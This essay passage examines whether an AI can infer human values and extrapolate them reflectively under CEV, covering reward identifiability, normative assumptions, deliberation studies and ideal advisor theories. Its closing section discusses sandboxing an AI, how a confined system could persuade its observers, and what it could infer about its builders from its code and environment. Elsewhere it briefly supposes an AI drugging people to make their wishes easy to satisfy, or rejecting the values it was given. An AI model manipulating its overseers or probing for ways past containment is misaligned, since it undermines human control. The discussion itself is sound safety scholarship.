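Other choices can help a little. If the same person picks B over C 73% of the time, then β times the gap between B and C is about 1. As long as β is the same for both choices, the gap between A and B is 2.2 times the gap between B and C, whatever the value of β. This is enough to advise one person, provided β is positive, since doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change what is best for them. It isn't enough for CEV, which depends on how strongly different people hold their wishes. Two people with gaps of 2.2 and 22 could behave identically, and the system would have to decide whether one of them should count for ten times as much. If β also varies between choices, perhaps because people choose more carefully when buying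 a house than when buying lunch, even the ratios between one person's gaps become uncertain.

The system learns more from people who make mistakes. Someone who always picked A would reveal only that A was better, not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, more generally, noisy comparisons between courses of events can identify the reward function more closely than perfectly accurate ones. But this relies on the mistakes following the softmax rule exactly. With other kinds of noise, the error rate may reveal much less about how much people care.

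### What a known planner leaves open

Even if the system knows the planner, including β, it can't always tell whether people do something for its own sake or for its consequences. Fred goes running every morning. He may enjoy running, or he may hate it and do it for his health.

Cao and colleagues work out how much this leaves open. In a world with 10 possible states and 3 actions in each, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy gives three probabilities for each state, but they have to add up to 1, so it supplies only 20 independent numbers. Ten remain free. They turn out to correspond to the long-run value of being in each state, which the observer can choose at will. For any such choice v, exactly one reward function fits:

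reward(s, a) = λ × ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the states that a leads to)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise in their choices, and γ is the weight they give to the next step compared with the present one.

Seeing the same person in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. If Fred develops a condition that means running no longer does him any good, and he knows this but runs anyway, he probably enjoys it. In the example with 10 states, a second environment gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ in the right way, the two together determine the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. Observing the person with a different γ can also remove the ambiguity. If Fred's rewards weren't really the same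 in both environments, there may be no solution, and the system would at least learn that one of its assumptions was false.

But two environments aren't always enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to see when they fail. In any one environment, reward can be moved between earlier and later steps without affecting behaviour. If doing this can produce the same altered reward function in both environments, the observer can't tell it from the original. And if the environments differ only just enough to rule this out, small errors in estimating Fred's behaviour can become large errors in his estimated rewards.

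Observing people in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their imaginary observer already knew what the person would do in every situation. The same problem appears in Cao and colleagues' formula, where reversing the signs of λ, v and every reward leaves the equation true in every environment. Their result requires λ to be known in advance.

Cao and colleagues attach rewards to actions in a given state. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on what happens next, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose Fred accepts a bet on a fair coin about half the time, so the softmax rule implies that the bet is worth 0 to him on average. He may value heads at 10 and tails at −10, or heads at 1,000 and tails at −1,000, or heads at −1,000 and tails at 1,000. While the coin is fair, he behaves the same in all three cases. If the coin becomes biased and lands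 heads 60% of the time, the bet is worth 2, 200 or −200 to him, respectively.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of different outcomes change, a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly in one environment may be practically unconstrained in another. They also show that most of the ambiguity is harmless if the system only has to choose the best actions in the environment where it learned. This helps little with extrapolation, because asking what Fred would want if he knew more and had lived longer means moving him to an environment nobody has observed.

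### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody knows the planner. Skalse and Abate write that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, and they don't expect any model to be entirely free of error. So it matters whether a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct reward function. They derive exact conditions under which errors in the standard models lead to faulty inferences. In experiments published in 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a wrong planner can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but that these errors shrink as the planner improves. Other researchers found that misjudging which options a person had can be catastrophic. If the system thinks Fred knew he could have had box B, it will treat his request for A as much stronger evidence of his preference than it is.

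Random noise is a poor model of human error because people repeat their mistakes. If someone resolves every evening to save money and spends it every morning, a system that expects only random errors will conclude after a few months that this person doesn't care about saving. In 2015 and 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues included particular biases in their model of how people plan, such as giving too much weight to the immediate present, and inferred the strength of those biases along with the person's preferences. Later work added many more biases from the psychological literature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this approach depends on psychologists having already found the biases that matter.

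The alternative is to learn the biases from data too. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that it had serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt of this kind, then under anonymous review, that used two assumptions. It assumed that the planner is close to noisily rational, so the search started with a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. It also assumed that the system could learn the planner from examples with known rewards.

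Either assumption could help in practice, but both come from outside the data. A search that starts from a near-rational planner is unlikely to end at an anti-rational one, because the researchers chose a starting point far from it. Examples with known rewards work only where someone already knows what the person wants, such as winning a game. The system then has to assume that people make the same sorts of mistakes when choosing a career or a spouse as when playing the game.

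Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more principled constraint called resource rationality, the idea that people's errors mostly result from using limited time and brainpower well. This would explain why people rely on rough heuristics and would make some planners much more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version in which biases that look irrational today were efficient in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats people's goals as roughly equivalent to reproductive success. The use of contraception shows that they aren't equivalent. The objection seems weaker if one uses resource rationality only to predict the form of people's mistakes, but one then has to specify another source for their goals.

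### What closes the gap

Inferring values from behaviour requires beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and nobody could learn them from observation alone.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it takes more information to specify a planner and a reward function than to specify the behaviour they produce. Suppose Fred either loves or hates bananas, and either pursues what he wants or avoids it, with all four combinations equally likely. Specifying the combination takes two bits. Fred eats bananas if he loves them and pursues what he wants, or if he hates them and avoids what he wants. Watching him eat one therefore supplies only one bit, and watching him eat them for the rest of his life wouldn't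 supply the other. Someone has to add the assumption that people generally pursue what they want.

In machine-learning terms, the assumptions work like labels on the data. Some come from the ordinary human understanding of other minds. If somebody is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry, and being angry isn't pleasant for them. Such assumptions seem so obvious that programmers may put them into a system without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious" errors in the data. Other assumptions are about how to resolve conflicts between someone's values, such as "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences", or how to idealise those values by removing unconscious prejudices and fears. These resemble the choices CEV's programmers would have to make in the initial dynamic. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out all the assumptions by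 hand would be prohibitively complex.

Regret, in the everyday sense, can't by itself show that someone made a mistake, because the system sees only the behaviour that expresses it. When Fred opens box A and groans, the system might infer that he didn't want an empty box. But the anti-rational pair explains the groan as easily as it explains everything else he does. If Fred systematically acts against his wishes, he may also groan when he gets what he wants. The system can treat the groan as evidence of a mistake only if it already assumes that people usually groan when they are disappointed.

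A system that treats what people do as what they want could harm them even if it predicted their behaviour perfectly. Gorman and Armstrong showed this by simulating a service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Each video had five features that matched users' preferences to varying degrees and five that exploited their irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. A recommender with complete information about the users, designed to get them to finish the video, succeeded about 77% of the time but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of around −2.4. One that picked the video they would most enjoy scored around +3, although users finished only about 46% of its videos. Because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas, we can't infer from the simulation how large the difference would be for real people.

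The same ambiguity affects manipulation. A complete policy includes what Fred would do if someone drugged him or bombarded him with propaganda. If he then spent all his money on the advertised product, it could mean that the drug took over his planner but left his values unchanged. It could also mean that he is perfectly rational and now values the product. A system that accepted the second explanation might drug people to give them wishes that are easy to satisfy.

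There is disagreement about how many assumptions would be needed. Assuming that people tend to pursue what they want rules out the anti-greedy pair, but not the greedy one, under which Fred pursues what he wants flawlessly. Adding that people sometimes make mistakes rules out the greedy pair too, but doesn't identify the mistakes. Adding assumptions one at a time could take very long, but a few might be enough for the system to find the rest. For example, it might assume that people are usually right when they calmly describe one of their own past choices as a mistake. That assumption fits in one sentence, and the system could apply it to the many mistakes people have described. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason for despair, and they point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so people must already share some such assumptions.

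Normative assumptions also have an advantage for a confined system. They aren't observations, so the programmers can write them in before sealing the system. But an assumption about whose testimony to trust is not much use to a system that receives no testimony.

### The alien who trusted the wrong statements

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* shows how an assumption about testimony could fail. An alien he calls aAlice studies humans. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and different things when they are emotional than when they are calm. In her own species, authentic statements are the ones made in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes the same is true of humans.

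She finds much support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and their deferential behaviour fits the praise. Some people write calmly that strong emotion is more authentic, which she takes as an accidental admission of the truth. Public statements contradict one another, as do private ones, and she has theories about why.

If we calmly explained her mistake in private, she would politely agree and ignore us, since she thinks calm private statements are a social convention. If we instead made a passionate public speech, other people's speeches would contradict it. Ours would also sound odd because we had planned it calmly, and she might reasonably add a rule that emotional speeches written to express calm opinions don't count. Armstrong notes that this rule would be true, and that it would make her harder to correct.

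He distinguishes a strong claim, that even a perfectly rational alien with unlimited time couldn't learn how human minds work, from a weaker one, that a clever alien with a lot of data couldn't do it in a reasonable time. The story shows only that the weaker claim could be true. It also depends heavily on Alice's confidence, which one reader found surprising. A more careful alien would keep several theories in mind and avoid drastic action. Still, if several theories predicted the same behaviour, more observation wouldn't help her choose between them.

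Another reader proposed ignoring what aliens say and watching how they obtain and use energy, because energy is always scarce. Armstrong replied that an alien who applied this to us would see many opportunities for profit that we leave unused and conclude that we don't want to be rich. The reader suggested that we may just not have noticed them. A further reply was that most people really do care more about fitting in than about being rich. The first explanation attributes the unused opportunities to the planner and the second attributes them to the reward function, but both fit the same behaviour.

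A more promising suggestion was to find facts that people have a motive to lie about and check whether their public or their private statements are more often true. That could work for facts, which the alien can check independently, but it is much less clear how she would check a statement about what somebody values. Armstrong replied that experimental psychologists, who design such tests, start out with a human understanding of other minds. Even humans don't fully agree on what the alien ought to learn. One reader denied that calm private speech is closer to people's real values, because some people use excitement to express things they would otherwise hold back.

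An AI trained on human writing would be better placed than aAlice, because along with the language it could absorb much of the human understanding of minds, including countless remarks about who was mistaken and who didn't really mean it. This is probably the best reason to think the problem is easier in practice than in theory. It doesn't contradict the theorem, since such remarks are labels that people have supplied. But aAlice had access to human writing too, and she misread it because of her assumptions about which statements to believe. A system that learned from text would also need a way to decide which of the many conflicting judgements in it to act on.

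The deepest disagreement in the comments was over whether there is a fact about someone's preferences for the system to get right. A reader argued that he knows his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them. Armstrong answered that someone's preferences are "an interpretation of that system, not a fact about that system", and that although most interpretations are stupid, nothing in the brain determines which one is correct. Looking inside the brain would reduce the number of labels needed, because one could point to a region and call it a pleasure centre, but some labels would still be needed. The reader came to think that his proposal only moved the problem, because someone would still have to specify which part of the simulated brain feels as if it has values. A normative assumption is a hypothesis if there is a fact about which part that is; otherwise it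 is closer to a decision, which people can make differently without error.

### Whether values are reward functions at all

All of this work represents values as a reward function, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think is a mistake. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and evaluative concepts, and sometimes can't rank two options based on their values.

Someone who can't decide between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may not be indifferent between them. If she were, a slightly higher salary for doctors would settle the matter, but it may well leave her undecided. A softmax model can't distinguish indifference from incomparability. If similar people choose medicine half the time, the model will assign the two careers equal value, even though they may not be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing values by several numbers, or by ranges of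 numbers, instead of a single score. They also want systems to learn the concepts that people use when they decide. They add that a reward for each separate step can't express preferences about how events unfold over time, although Armstrong and Mindermann allow a state to include the whole history up to that point, which handles at least some of these cases.

This criticism seems largely right as a description of people, but a better representation of values wouldn't remove the need for normative assumptions. If we replaced the reward function with a full account of Fred's reasons, loyalties and ideals, there would still be an indifferent planner that ignores the account and produces Fred's behaviour. The anti-rational rival might disappear, since loyalty has no obvious exact opposite. But the richer account contains more information than a list of scores, so behaviour would leave more of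 it undetermined.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that nobody should try to align one powerful AI with the preferences of all humanity. They prefer many systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. Such a system could work while knowing much less about anyone's deepest values than CEV requires. It would still need to recognise when an instruction was a mistake, because a good assistant who knew the diamond wasn't in box A wouldn't just hand Fred that box.

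## Evidence about what people would think after reflection

Even if an observer could infer from Fred's behaviour exactly what he values today, CEV would still require a prediction about what a better-informed Fred would value. No person has ever known everything relevant and thought about it for a thousand years, so the prediction is counterfactual and can't be checked against an observed case.

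Knowing people's present values isn't enough to infer what they would value after reflection. A simple robot with the goal "maximise paperclips" written in one place in its code would keep that goal however much it learned, and would only get better at making paperclips. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, in a 2021 essay on idealised values, that human values aren't stored in one place like this. They are mixed up with beliefs and habits of thought, and reflection can change all of these at once. A perfect description of Fred today might include his loyalty to his family, his feeling that strangers matter too, and his discomfort when these conflict. It needn't include a resolution, since Fred may not have reached one.

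### Records, wishes and models

The most direct evidence comes from people who have already changed their minds. If most people who learn how a vaccine works stop objecting to it, someone who still objects would probably stop too after learning the same thing. But people who study a question have usually chosen to, and may differ from people who haven't. Experimenters can solve this problem by choosing at random who gets the information. It is harder to tell from a record whether a change of mind was an improvement. For example, before-and-after interviews with recruits to a cult might look much like interviews with students who took a good ethics course.

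People's wishes about how they want to change are evidence about what they would think after reflection. Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, which is evidence that he would see losing his hatred as progress. Philosophers disagree about how much such ideals can settle. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) argues that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) takes her to be objecting that full information accounts identify a person with their current motives, although the person's ideals may conflict with those motives. He replies that the ideals are among the motives. If he is right, an observer who knew Fred's current motives exactly would already know his ideals. The observer still wouldn't know which ideals should take priority when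 they conflict with one another, or whether Fred would keep an ideal once he saw what he would have to give up for it.

A causal model of Fred's mind could extrapolate furthest, because researchers could run it forward into circumstances that no real person has lived through. Language models that imitate individuals are a crude attempt at such a model. But researchers can check the model only over periods that real people live through, and small errors add up. If each simulated year independently had a 99.9% chance of staying faithful to Fred, the simulation would have a 37% chance of staying faithful for a thousand years. At 99% a year, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

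The simulated Fred also needs a world to live in. Suppose that believers in astrology built the simulation and adjusted it until the planets governed people's lives as the believers expected. A Fred who spent a thousand years there would come to believe in astrology, and with good reason. Even in an accurate world, somebody would have to decide what he reads, whom he meets and when to stop, because the model only predicts what Fred would say after a given course of reflection.

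### What happens when people deliberate

Political scientists have studied reflection through deliberative polls, a method devised by James Fishkin. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups with moderators, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered US voters for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. A control group answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin and his colleagues reported large changes among those who attended, mostly towards less polarised views. For example, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third among Republican participants.

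This is good evidence that many people's political opinions change after a few days of information and discussion. But four days is only about one ninety-thousandth of a thousand years. The questions were also mostly about policy, and a voter can change their mind about refugees after learning how the government screens them, without caring any more or less about foreigners. And the organisers chose the briefing material and the experts, so the poll tested only one of many possible courses of reflection.

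In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether a language model could act as a mediator. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The model drafted a statement intended to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their stated positions were closer together after mediation.

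Participants' positions did not converge in the same way when they exchanged opinions without a mediator, so the convergence depended on the procedure as well as on the people and their arguments. The experiment doesn't show which procedure came closer to what the participants would think after long reflection, because nobody knows what that is. It also involved very little reflection, since participants only read some other opinions and a summary, and wrote a criticism.

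Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, also in 2024, asked people which changes in values they consider improvements. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion, and helped them describe what they would pay attention to in that situation. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one such value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from values to ones judged wiser. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

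Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the evidence that extrapolation needs, because its questions cover the direction of change and not only opinions before and after. However, the participants judged transitions that they had mostly not made themselves. Their answers show what they now think becoming wiser would involve, and wiser versions of them might disagree. Feeling well represented also isn't evidence that the graph is correct, since people might give fairly good ratings to an interviewer who listened carefully and then drew the arrows at random, at least until they saw the arrows.

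### Sobel's objections

Philosophers considered this kind of reflection long before anyone proposed giving its results to an AI. One response to mistakes like Fred's request for the wrong box is to define a person's good as whatever they would want if they were fully informed. Versions of this idea go back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. But a fully informed person already knows when a film starts and has no wish to look it up, while the actual person may need to. Peter Railton therefore proposed in 1986 that we consider what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes this informed self as an "Ideal Advisor".

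Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* finds four objections in his article and applies them to extrapolating a single person's volition.

One problem is that there are too many advisers. Fred at 20 and Fred at 60 see things differently, and their fully informed versions might too. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their judgements against one another.

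Sobel claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent thirty years in a monastery can't then find out what it is like to be a trader who never thought about religion. To avoid this bias, the adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser may judge it badly. He also suggests that the process might drive the adviser insane.

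Finally, an adviser who had experienced perfection might conclude that Fred would be better off dead than living his ordinary life, much as we might think we would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage.

*Against Utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument step by step and attacks the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, an adviser who judges some lives imperfectly can still be useful. The essay adds that a demand for perfection would defeat every ethical theory. Computer scientists have proved that no program can answer every question about what other programs will do, so anyone can invent a case in which the right action depends on an answer that nobody can compute. The essay also cites Murphy's related suggestion that a theory requiring less than full information might escape Sobel's criticisms, and it mentions a 2006 thesis by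 Anton Tupa, who thought that an adviser could assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it.

Yudkowsky replied along similar lines in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubted that having lived a life is always an advantage in judging it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want a system to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would want the system to judge possible experiences by his present values, including concern for his future self. This seems right about heroin but is harder to apply to parenthood, which also changes what people want, and which many would say they understood only after becoming parents.

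He thought the last objection might come from a known bias. People typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, so an adviser used to perfection would see Fred's life as a terrible loss. The system could avoid this by making the adviser score each outcome on its own rather than against the adviser's own position. But unless the adviser counts being dead as neutral, bias against losses can't be the whole explanation, because death would be an even larger loss.

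*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a parliament. The system would simulate versions of Fred from various ages and courses of development and have them vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life, which avoids the problems with amnesia, and voting would combine their views into a single result. The article acknowledges that no member would have all the experience needed to compare every life, and that if most of Fred's possible lives drove him mad, random selection might fill the parliament with mad versions of him. A reader also asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts it as a final solution between people. A different voting rule might also change the result.

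The theories Sobel attacked were meant to define what is good for Fred, whereas CEV is a technique for finding it out well enough to act on. This gives CEV an advantage, because it can be defended as an approximation, provided that there is something to approximate. David Enoch used the example of a watch in a 2005 article, quoted in a comment on *Against Utilitarianism*. We make sure that a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if reflective Fred's verdict is what makes something good for him, it isn't obvious why that verdict should come from a well-informed Fred rather than a drunk one. One answer is that Fred himself would rather trust the informed one, but then the authority of reflection comes from his present wishes, which may not determine a single way of reflecting.

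### Many ways to idealise one person

Carlsmith's argument starts from this difficulty, and one of his examples is an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to the altruist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. The altruist may regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. They can predict the novel's effect perfectly and still not know whether their idealised self should have read it.

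One possible test would exclude any method of persuasion that works whatever its message, such as a pattern of pixels that can make people believe anything. It would also exclude the attachment people form to whatever town they grow up in, which few would want to remove as mind control. The test wouldn't exclude the novel, because the novel works through what it says.

Full information doesn't settle the matter either. It corrects mistakes about means, such as asking for box A in the false belief that it holds the diamond, but Carlsmith assumes, with Hume, that facts alone don't tell anyone what to want for its own sake. Someone torn between loyalty and fairness could learn every fact and still be torn. A being with full information would also hardly resemble the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light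 bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. Given a choice between that world and a world of happy puppies, he isn't sure he should defer to this other self. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a similar worry that if a person's good isn't tied to the person's motives, it is unclear why anyone should take an interest in it.

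Another option is to choose the procedure according to Fred's present wishes. But those wishes may conflict, and he may want a procedure that would stop him from ever correcting a false belief. He may also reject his favourite procedure once he sees that it would make him give up his family. If he should instead use the procedure he would choose after reflection, we have to specify the kind of reflection, because almost any procedure could lead him to approve of it. For example, if someone brainwashed Fred into loving paperclips, he would probably approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

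Carlsmith concludes that there may be no fact about the world or about Fred that singles out one idealised Fred as the authority on what he should value. In his view, it is at some point up to Fred to choose among these idealised versions of himself, and the choice partly creates his values. Readers who believe in objective moral facts will reject this metaethical conclusion. But such facts would help a system extrapolate people's values only if some course of reflection reliably led people to them, and someone would still have to know which one.

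Carlsmith still sees some use in idealised selves. If nearly all of his own would reject something, such as spending their lives eating bricks, he has a good reason to reject it too. In a reply to the essay, another reader suggested extrapolating in small steps, with the person approving each one before the next. The early steps would be easier to trust because they would mostly remove danger and distraction. Later steps would have to settle the hard questions Carlsmith raises, and a long series of small steps can end almost anywhere.

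### Two orders, two wills

The problem is clearest if the system knows everything about Fred, who is writing his will and will hear two arguments. One is that strangers' needs matter as much as his family's. The other is that people's strongest duties are to those closest to them, and that even weighing a daughter against a stranger is wrong.

Suppose Fred's opinion runs from −2 (everything to his family) to +2 (everything to strangers), and he starts at 0. Each argument moves him two points in its direction, as far as the scale allows, but he dismisses an argument if he already leans more than one point the other way. If he hears the argument for strangers first, he goes to +2 and then dismisses the argument for family as sentimental. If he hears the argument for family first, he goes to −2 and then dismisses the argument for strangers as cold. In either case, hearing both arguments again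 won't change his opinion, however often he hears them.

The order of the arguments wouldn't matter if they were evidence about a fact and Fred followed Bayes' rule. If one piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4 and another halved them, together they would double the odds in either order. So if the order of the evidence changes Fred's final belief about which box holds the diamond, he has made a mistake, and the system can correct it. The system can't correct his will in this way unless somebody specifies how strongly each moral argument should count.

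A system that knew the rule could predict both results with certainty, so the spread between them doesn't come from ignorance about Fred, and observing him further wouldn't help. The system should report both wills and the order of the arguments that leads to each. Splitting the money equally would be a bad answer, because Fred would reject it after hearing the arguments in either order. The system should also report whatever the two wills have in common. Perhaps both would pay his debts first and leave nothing to the man who once swindled him. On the remaining points, it should report that reflection doesn't give an answer.

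Ten arguments could come in 3,628,800 orders, and a system might find that 70% of the orders end with the money going to strangers. That figure is a share of the orders, not the probability that Fred's volition favours strangers, and it counts all orders equally. In life some orders are more common than others, since children learn about family loyalty years before anyone tells them about impartial ethics. Programmers could weight the orders by how often they occur, or ask Fred which he would prefer, but these procedures might give different majorities.

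If Fred saw both wills in advance, he might just choose one. That would be useful evidence about what he wants now, but the system should report it as his present choice, not as a discovery about what reflection would have led him to want.

### Whether people would agree

If one person could reach either of two conclusions after reflection, eight billion people might reach a great many. Sceptics of CEV claim that human ethics has no shared core to extrapolate towards. People start with different values, and if values don't follow from facts, learning the same facts won't necessarily bring them into agreement. People who fully understood the human body would probably agree on most questions of diet, because the body limits what the answers can be, but it isn't clear that anything limits the answers in ethics to the same extent. Carlsmith told a reader that whether people's values would converge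 is an empirical question. He guessed that agents of all possible kinds would disagree a lot, and that where each ended up would depend a fair amount on where it started.

The deliberation experiments give the other side some support, because they found that people's views moved closer together. But the participants lived in one country, spoke the same language and had mostly grown up with the same institutions, so their disagreements may have been unusually easy to reduce. People can also agree out of politeness or because they want to finish.

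The main reply is that CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything, because the AI acts only where their extrapolated wishes cohere. Proof that people would disagree about most moral questions would reduce what the AI may do, possibly to preventing a few disasters, but it wouldn't refute CEV.

This is a good answer to the fear that CEV would force one group's morality on everyone else, but a weaker defence of CEV's usefulness, because the AI would have nothing to do if the shared part were empty. Leaving things alone is also not neutral for everybody. People living under a cruel government might reasonably object to an AI that could help them but waited until their rulers' extrapolated volitions agreed. CEV gives extra weight to strong, clear wishes, which might help them.

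Agreement can also be an accident of the procedure. Suppose everyone were like Fred and heard the two arguments in an order chosen at random for each person. Humanity would split almost exactly in half, and the AI would leave everyone's will alone. If everyone heard the argument for strangers first, perhaps because the system extrapolated them together in one shared culture, all eight billion would agree that the money should go to strangers. If that order were reversed, they would all leave everything to their families. The clause about having grown up farther together makes it a real possibility that everyone would hear the arguments in the same order. Before acting on such agreement, the system should repeat the extrapolation with the arguments in other orders and with different people influencing one another, and treat as shared only those wishes that appear each time.

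## What a system with no data about the world could work out

Extrapolating Fred, in whatever order he hears the arguments, requires a model of Fred. A system in a strict formal sandbox has mathematics and perhaps a simulated world, but no record of Fred or anyone else. A short argument concludes that it could never learn what human beings value:

1. Human values are contingent, meaning that they could have been different.
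2. Contingent facts don't follow from mathematics.
3. The sandbox supplies only mathematics.

The claim that contingent facts don't follow from mathematics is the hardest to deny. The number 17 is prime whether Fred wants the diamond or the box, so neither that fact nor any other theorem is evidence of which he wants.

The system could still work out plenty of mathematics, though. In the 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people rarely learn any mathematics through their senses that they couldn't in principle work out with their eyes closed. With enough memory, a closed system could simulate universes larger than ours, watch the inhabitants study their stars, and copy their books. Looking at the real stars mainly tells observers their own location in the universe.

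A closed system could even breed creatures with values of their own. Yudkowsky imagines a program that puts 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms through a competition and prints out the winner. The rules of the competition completely determine the winner, so it contains no more information than they do, however intricate it looks. Random changes to the organisms would add information, but that information would not be about Fred.

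The system could learn a large number of conditional truths. It could prove that anyone who weighs arguments by Fred's rule will leave his money to strangers if he hears the argument for strangers first, and do the same for every other rule and order. But it couldn't find out which of the people described in these proofs exist. It could also look for faults in the extrapolation procedure. The flaw that Cederborg found in Bostrom's bargaining model, which lets 1% of people hold everyone else to ransom, follows from arithmetic and an assumption about how bad hell is. A sealed system could find many such flaws, which would be a real contribution to CEV.

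### Morality by reason alone

The contingency of human values would matter less if a system could discover what is right by reasoning. In *The singularity*, Chalmers (2010) contrasts two views of how values relate to rationality. David Hume thought that values are independent of rationality, so a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and more intelligent systems are also more rational, systems that became far more intelligent than us would also become far more moral.

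Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that intelligence and rationality might not always go together, and that Kant may have had in mind a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. He also warns that if Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational. A system built to follow CEV might then reject it.

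Suppose a sealed system proves that lying is always wrong. The proof establishes something about how Fred ought to behave, but CEV is about what Fred would want if he knew more and thought faster. Fred might follow every step of the proof and still want to lie to protect his daughter. Whether people who understand a moral proof come to care about its conclusion depends on human psychology, and the system has no data on that.

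A follower of Kant could reply that if Fred still wants to lie, he isn't fully rational yet, so the extrapolation should continue until he is. Everyone's extrapolated self would then agree about lying, whatever they were like before, and the system could answer moral questions without knowing anything about particular people. But this makes perfect rationality the goal of extrapolation. CEV also refers to the people we wish we were, and people may not wish to be perfectly rational.

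Even then, the system would know only part of what Fred wants. No moral proof could show which box holds the diamond, whom he loves or what he likes to eat. The system would also need facts to apply moral rules. It might prove that people should keep their promises, for example, without knowing what Fred had promised. So if Kant was right, a sealed system might learn some limits on what it may do to people, but it would still need facts about them to find their volition.

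### Keeping information from leaking in

A system in a sandbox that let nothing in would have only mathematics to work with, and Chalmers doubts that anyone could build such a sandbox. He proposed a simulated world, which he calls the leakproof singularity, where AI systems could design better AI systems, perhaps for many generations, while people watched and judged whether the results were benign. He concedes that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people have to observe it for it to be of any use, and whatever they observe has some effect on them.

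A very intelligent system with access to human texts could exploit this effect, because it could model much of human psychology and work out what would persuade its observers. Chalmers therefore recommends that people not communicate with it or give it any information about themselves. He also recommends minimizing design quirks and any hints that its world has designers. He expects some information to get in anyway, because people have to design the world and the system can make inferences from the design. He jokingly compares such inferences to an "unintelligent design" movement, which would look for signs of design that reveal the creators' weaknesses.

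Chalmers counts it as a success if the system learns nothing about people, whereas CEV needs that knowledge as an input. The two aims might be compatible if they applied at different times, and Chalmers does describe stages. If the early systems seemed benign and helpful, people would allow limited communication with them and later connect them to the outside world. But at the first stage, people would have to judge a system that had never had a chance to learn human values. They might find out that it treats its simulated neighbours well, but not whether it would extrapolate Fred's volition correctly.

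### What the traces could show

A system that could read its own code would have evidence about whoever wrote it. Chalmers mentions a design that would prevent this, in which one process simulates the world and a separate one runs its inhabitants' minds. An inhabitant who examined its own body wouldn't find a brain, and would probably conclude that minds aren't physical. But it also couldn't study or improve its own workings unless the builders gave it special access, so builders who want the system to improve itself may have to let it read its code.

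Some inferences from code and other traces seem plausible:

| Trace | What it might reveal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The system's code | What the builders rewarded it for, and how they divide a problem into parts | Whether they cared about the task or somebody paid them to set it |
| Its hardware | Limits on speed and memory, and errors caused by a physical environment | What the builders would do with better hardware |
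| Its problem set | What the builders couldn't solve or wanted to check | What they wanted the answers for |
| Its simulated world | What the builders find familiar, such as three dimensions or separate bodies | Whether they like these things or just copied them |

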